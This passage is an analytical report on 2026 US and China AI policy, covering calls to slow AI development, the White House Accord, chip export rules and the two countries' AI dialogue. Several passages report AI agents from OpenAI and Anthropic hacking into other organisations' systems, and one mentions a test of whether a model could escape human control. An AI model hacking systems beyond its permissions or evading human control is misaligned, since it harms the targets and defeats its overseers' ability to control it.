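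Bessent already had a domestic reason to worry about AI. Banks feared that advanced models could lead to an outage that stopped them from sending money, and Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that such threats had drawn him into the subject. Yet while the two models were offline, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). A senior official can evidently put losing to China first and still worry about what an American model might do.

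The shutdown may also have been part of a feud. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei "a liar". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his argument doesn't depend on it. If retaliation was the motive, the shutdown is little evidence of whether the government would put safety ahead of a race.

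Parrack's version of pacing would slow research and leave existing models in use. The June order did nearly the reverse. It took finished models away from customers, and it affected research mainly by denying those models to Anthropic's foreign staff. Its legal basis was doubtful because the government relied on export law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23.

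Other policies from the same weeks were much gentler. In May several developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to new models, and a June executive order made voluntary review before release official policy. EY notes that the administration had shelved an earlier draft when White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their buying procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Rasser concludes that the government had few options between closed-door pressure and an emergency ban, and he wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models.

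### How officials answered the calls to slow down

Amodei published his proposal for pacing on September 12, and Trump responded the next day. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins." He also said guardrails were possible.

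Trump and Parrack agree that the United States is ahead, but Parrack thinks the lead is large enough to use some of it for safety, while Trump wants to protect all of it. Much of the difference comes from the belief that the race will end with one winner taking everything, which would mean that no lead is large enough to relax before then.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. He warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and he wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety. But Amodei had proposed only a slowdown limited by the American lead, not a moratorium, and in principle that limit answers Johnson's objection.

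David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This argument didn't depend on China. He also suggested that they were afraid of lawsuits.

His answer would suit a company willing to slow down alone, but Amodei wanted the companies to act together. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains why this would require the government's help. Officials would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and then write the companies' agreement into law, so that none could gain by breaking it. Some argue that Trump could even use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

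Bessent's race language was at least as strong as Trump's, but he was more open to cooperation. On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The following week he told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with China, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). The next day, Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. By early October he was criticizing AI "alarmism" but conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

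Bessent's race framing did not rule out talks with China. Taken literally, his claim that nothing else would matter leaves no room for a shared catastrophic risk, but eight days later he was ready to discuss such risks with China. None of these officials, however, agreed that the government should slow AI down.

Public opinion doesn't easily explain the refusal. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and 55 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The industry had given generously to Trump's allies, including $25 million that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife donated to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. But the donations don't fully explain the refusal either, because by September 2026 OpenAI's chief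 executive was among those calling for caution.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's refusal to slow AI development to his view that AI leadership is central to competition with China and to his preference for minimal regulation. He had acted on that preference since his first day back in office. The comparison with China therefore gave him a justification for a position he already held, although he may also have believed the comparison.

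### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. The Straits Times adds that auditors would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking into other systems.

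Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though no law enforces it. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord vaguely mentions possible future laws. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

The Accord does not limit the speed of development, so it is not pacing. On the day he signed it, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. But the Accord asks companies for more safety checks, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a government that is racing. It followed reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and a new assessment of China had no evident role in it.

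### The export rule of November 2026

The administration tightened its chip controls on November 19, when a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries took effect. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides companies based in China with "significant" computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

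The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, has about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centers that share their computing work over a network count as a single data center. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

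The evidence behind this rule was more specific than Sullivan's in 2022. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from American chips in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting some chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

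Officials had reason to suspect a problem long before they issued the rule. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's top lawyer. If these accounts are right, trade bargaining and lobbying helped delay action on a known weakness.

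Democrats won the midterm elections in November and portrayed the result partly as a protest against the power of technology companies. Leaks about Megaspeed then drew attention to Jensen Huang's ties to its former head, and Huang resigned from Nvidia. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and the Commerce Department issued it. Members of Congress had been pressing for such a step, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

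The administration announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. A government trying not to offend China would have waited, unless Trump wanted leverage. The evidence about rented chips determined the rule's contents, but officials acted on that evidence only after a scandal and a dispute between two departments.

The rule could make it less risky for the United States to pace its own AI development by preserving the American lead in compute. But Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, had dismissed alarm about AI six weeks earlier.

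## How has China responded to the American framing?

Critics who reason from the spiral model expect American talk of a race to make China develop AI faster. Testing this requires separating the effect of what American officials said from the effects of what they and American companies did and what Chinese leaders already wanted.

### The AI plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Gregory Allen (2019), who made four trips to China in 2018 for conferences and meetings on AI, argued in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that American strategy documents and the Go-playing program AlphaGo had influenced the plan.

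DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's top player. Between the two matches, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for AI research. China published its plan nine months after those documents and two months after Ke's defeat.

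The dates fit Allen's account, but neither influence framed AI as a race. AlphaGo showed what the technology could do, and the White House documents dealt mainly with research, jobs and safety. The research plan noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of deep learning papers, but it didn't call on Americans to beat China. Chinese officials may have read these documents to learn what a competitor thought was worth funding.

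China's ambition to lead in technology also predated AlphaGo's match against Lee and the American plans. In 2015, the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move into advanced manufacturing, and listed AI among the priorities of its internet policy. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, five months before the White House documents. AlphaGo and the American planners probably made AI more prominent in Beijing and may have brought the 2017 plan forward, but they didn't create that ambition.

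The plan then contributed to race framing in the United States, where intelligence agencies still cited its 2030 goal in their 2025 threat assessment. An American example had helped produce a Chinese target, which Americans later treated as evidence of a contest. This kind of loop can start without hostile language on either side, and officials would not necessarily stop it just by moderating their speeches.

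### Did chip controls push China to make its own?

American export controls are more likely than speeches to have made China hurry. Jensen Huang argued for years that they would push China to build its own chip industry sooner. The money that China's main state-backed chip fund has raised gives his argument some support:

| Year | Money raised | American limits by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | No broad limits on advanced chips |
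| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese companies |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools |

The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. We would expect this growth if the controls spurred China to invest more, but chip factories also became more expensive over the decade, and three rounds are too few to separate the causes.

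The counterargument is that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. The fund's first round came eight years before the October 2022 controls. By 2015 China had also set a goal of making about 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025. It was still far from that goal in 2021, when the market-research firm IC Insights put the share at under 17 percent, even counting chips from foreign-owned factories in China.

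Both arguments can be right because one is about the Chinese government and the other is about Chinese companies. The government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese technology companies preferred to buy from Nvidia, and subsidies alone couldn't change that. Once Washington cut off their access to the best foreign chips, they had to consider Chinese chips more seriously. The controls may therefore have changed the companies' behavior more than the government's aims.

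China's greater effort may not produce more chips, because the controls also deny it the best chip-making tools. Anthropic's *2028* cites estimates that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. If they are right, China could try much harder and still fall further behind. Critics of the controls tend to emphasize China's effort, while supporters emphasize its chip output.

Washington partly reversed its export controls in January 2026, when it made Nvidia's H200 chip easier to sell to China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. The lack of orders suggests that the controls were not the only thing driving China toward self-reliance, since Chinese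 companies would otherwise have rushed to buy.

The lack of orders could mean that China wanted independence all along, or that the earlier controls convinced Chinese leaders never again to depend on an American supplier, which one friendlier rule would not undo. The strict conditions on H200 licenses may also have put buyers off. In any of these cases, Washington can't easily restore China's old dependence by relaxing its rules. This is evidence about the effect of restrictions, not of race language.

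### Is China running the same race?

A country can speed up its AI development without pursuing the same goals as its rivals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress" and attributes this to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. After several Chinese releases in the summer of 2026, JPMorgan analysts similarly judged that the United States still led in capability while China competed on cost, openness and distribution.

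The two causes Brookings names have different implications. If policy is the main cause, Chinese leaders want cheap AI in factories and offices more than they want AGI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found. An American pause would then be less dangerous than its opponents fear, because China would not be racing to build AGI. If a shortage of chips is the main cause, Chinese companies are adapting to the shortage and might pursue AGI as soon as they had enough compute.

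Some evidence supports the second reading. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, recently said that making self-improving AI safe will require international cooperation. Leaders of Chinese labs are evidently thinking about the most advanced systems. But their government may have other priorities, and it controls much of the money and electricity they would need.

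Chinese companies have also begun to pay more attention to safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent came with a safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek has hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. These steps suggest that the companies care about more than overtaking the Americans, though a good safety record may also help them win customers abroad.

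### How Chinese state media read the slowdown debate

American race language reaches Chinese readers quickly. Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development on September 12, 2026, and President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. On September 14, the Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which quoted Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that concern about China was pushing safety aside in American policy, much the same complaint that American critics of race framing make.

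Two days later, however, the newspaper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented Amodei's plan and the officials' refusal as two ways of containing China. It pointed to Amodei's wish to keep the American lead and his call for tighter chip controls. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom both articles quote, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

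Bessent had said almost the same about China on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If people on both sides really believe this, they are in a trust dilemma and reassurance could help, but it won't help if they say it only to excuse their own speed.

The articles can't show which it is, because editors at a party newspaper choose experts who fit its line, and an English-language edition is written for foreigners. They do show the message China wanted foreigners to hear, that Washington was the one racing and that safety rules must not preserve the American lead. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official version when he warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

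Chinese specialists had made a more detailed case in May, when Trump visited Beijing. The newsletter aisafetychina summarizes the views of several in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the race narrative increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan described a security dilemma, warning that each country may make both less secure by seeking safety in technological advantage. She wanted cooperation but said China would not accept risk rules that the United States had defined alone. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, kept the race metaphor but proposed a "race to the top" on safety.

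### China's own export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that look like a copy of American policy. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

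Chinese authorities were already discussing limits on foreign access to their best models in July, according to Quartz (2026), so the idea was not a sudden reply to Amodei or to the American rule of November. China had similarly restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020, while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

Rivalry is a plausible motive, since the controls would give Beijing something to trade for American concessions, as its limits on rare earths did in 2025. Concern about safety is another. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and a government worried about dangerous models would also want some control over where they go. Whichever the motive, the draft is hard to count as racing, because it would not make Chinese labs work faster and might cost them foreign business. It suggests that Beijing now thinks some Chinese AI is good enough to guard.

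### What the September summit agreed

The United States and China had something to sign in 2026, which suggests that rivalry does not rule out cooperation. Their earlier record was poor. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement and no project. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years.

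Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed a few days later. During Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents.

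The two governments described the deal differently. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and lists AI seventh.

Before the summit, the Center for American Progress proposed five modest outcomes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It did not expect a treaty, so its list is a fair test of how much the two sides achieved.

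| Proposal | Result in September |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent safety concerns | Agreed |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date to meet | A dialogue with a date, but no mention of pacing |
| A declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None published |
| A joint presidential statement on losing control of AI | None published |

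Even the incident channel has a large gap. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, American officials could call it an incident and report it at once, or call it an ordinary crime and say nothing. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

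The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Two days after the Chinese list appeared, Guo said Beijing wanted to continue the dialogue but saw the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

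### The meeting in Shenzhen

By November, Bessent expected more from the dialogue, saying in a speech on November 10 that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful because each country could use the other's tests to catch dangerous models. Six days later, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

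Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug at the airport. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

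This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the details come from Bessent. By Thorbecke's account, China's official summary had one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The word "involved" would permit a great deal, since a commander who approves a thousand targets picked by an AI system is involved in every decision.

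Thorbecke calls the result the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the separate session of the dialogue they had promised for November. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why did the talks happen?

AI incidents can't have started the process, because Trump and Xi agreed in mid-May to talk, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed only in July that their models had hacked other organizations. But worry about what AI could do was already growing. In May, a Chinese government-linked think tank cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast the risks were rising. By then, according to a Fudan University analysis, the two sides had narrowed the agenda to three specific risks, including unexpected AI failures.

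The incidents probably shaped the outcome of the talks. In September, after the July disclosures, the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Concern about catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing also had a selfish reason to listen, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. Chinese leaders probably think such a system is more likely to come from an American lab than a Chinese one.

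Rivalry creates a need for some kinds of cooperation. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies center in Beijing, warns that two powers that distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. Friendly countries would have less need for a hotline to prevent such mistakes. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But the rivalry between the US and China was just as intense in 2025, when there were no talks, so it doesn't explain the timing of the talks.

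A general improvement in relations explains the timing better. The two countries wanted to protect their trade truce and needed topics for several summits. Bessent led the American side on both trade and AI, and officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). If this explanation is right, the AI talks may last only as long as the truce, which runs until January 10, 2027.

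Competition seems to have limited what the talks produced. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of the agreed measures would slow either country's labs. Trump also disliked AI regulation for domestic reasons, so rivalry may not be the only cause.

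Officials in both countries have cooperated without giving up their claims about competition by declaring some subjects outside it. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition." Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV had asked Washington in a post to distinguish a genuine security threat from "merely technological competition." This approach works for hotlines and human control of weapons, but not for the speed of AI development, which the two governments regard as the heart of the competition and many AI researchers regard as the main threat.
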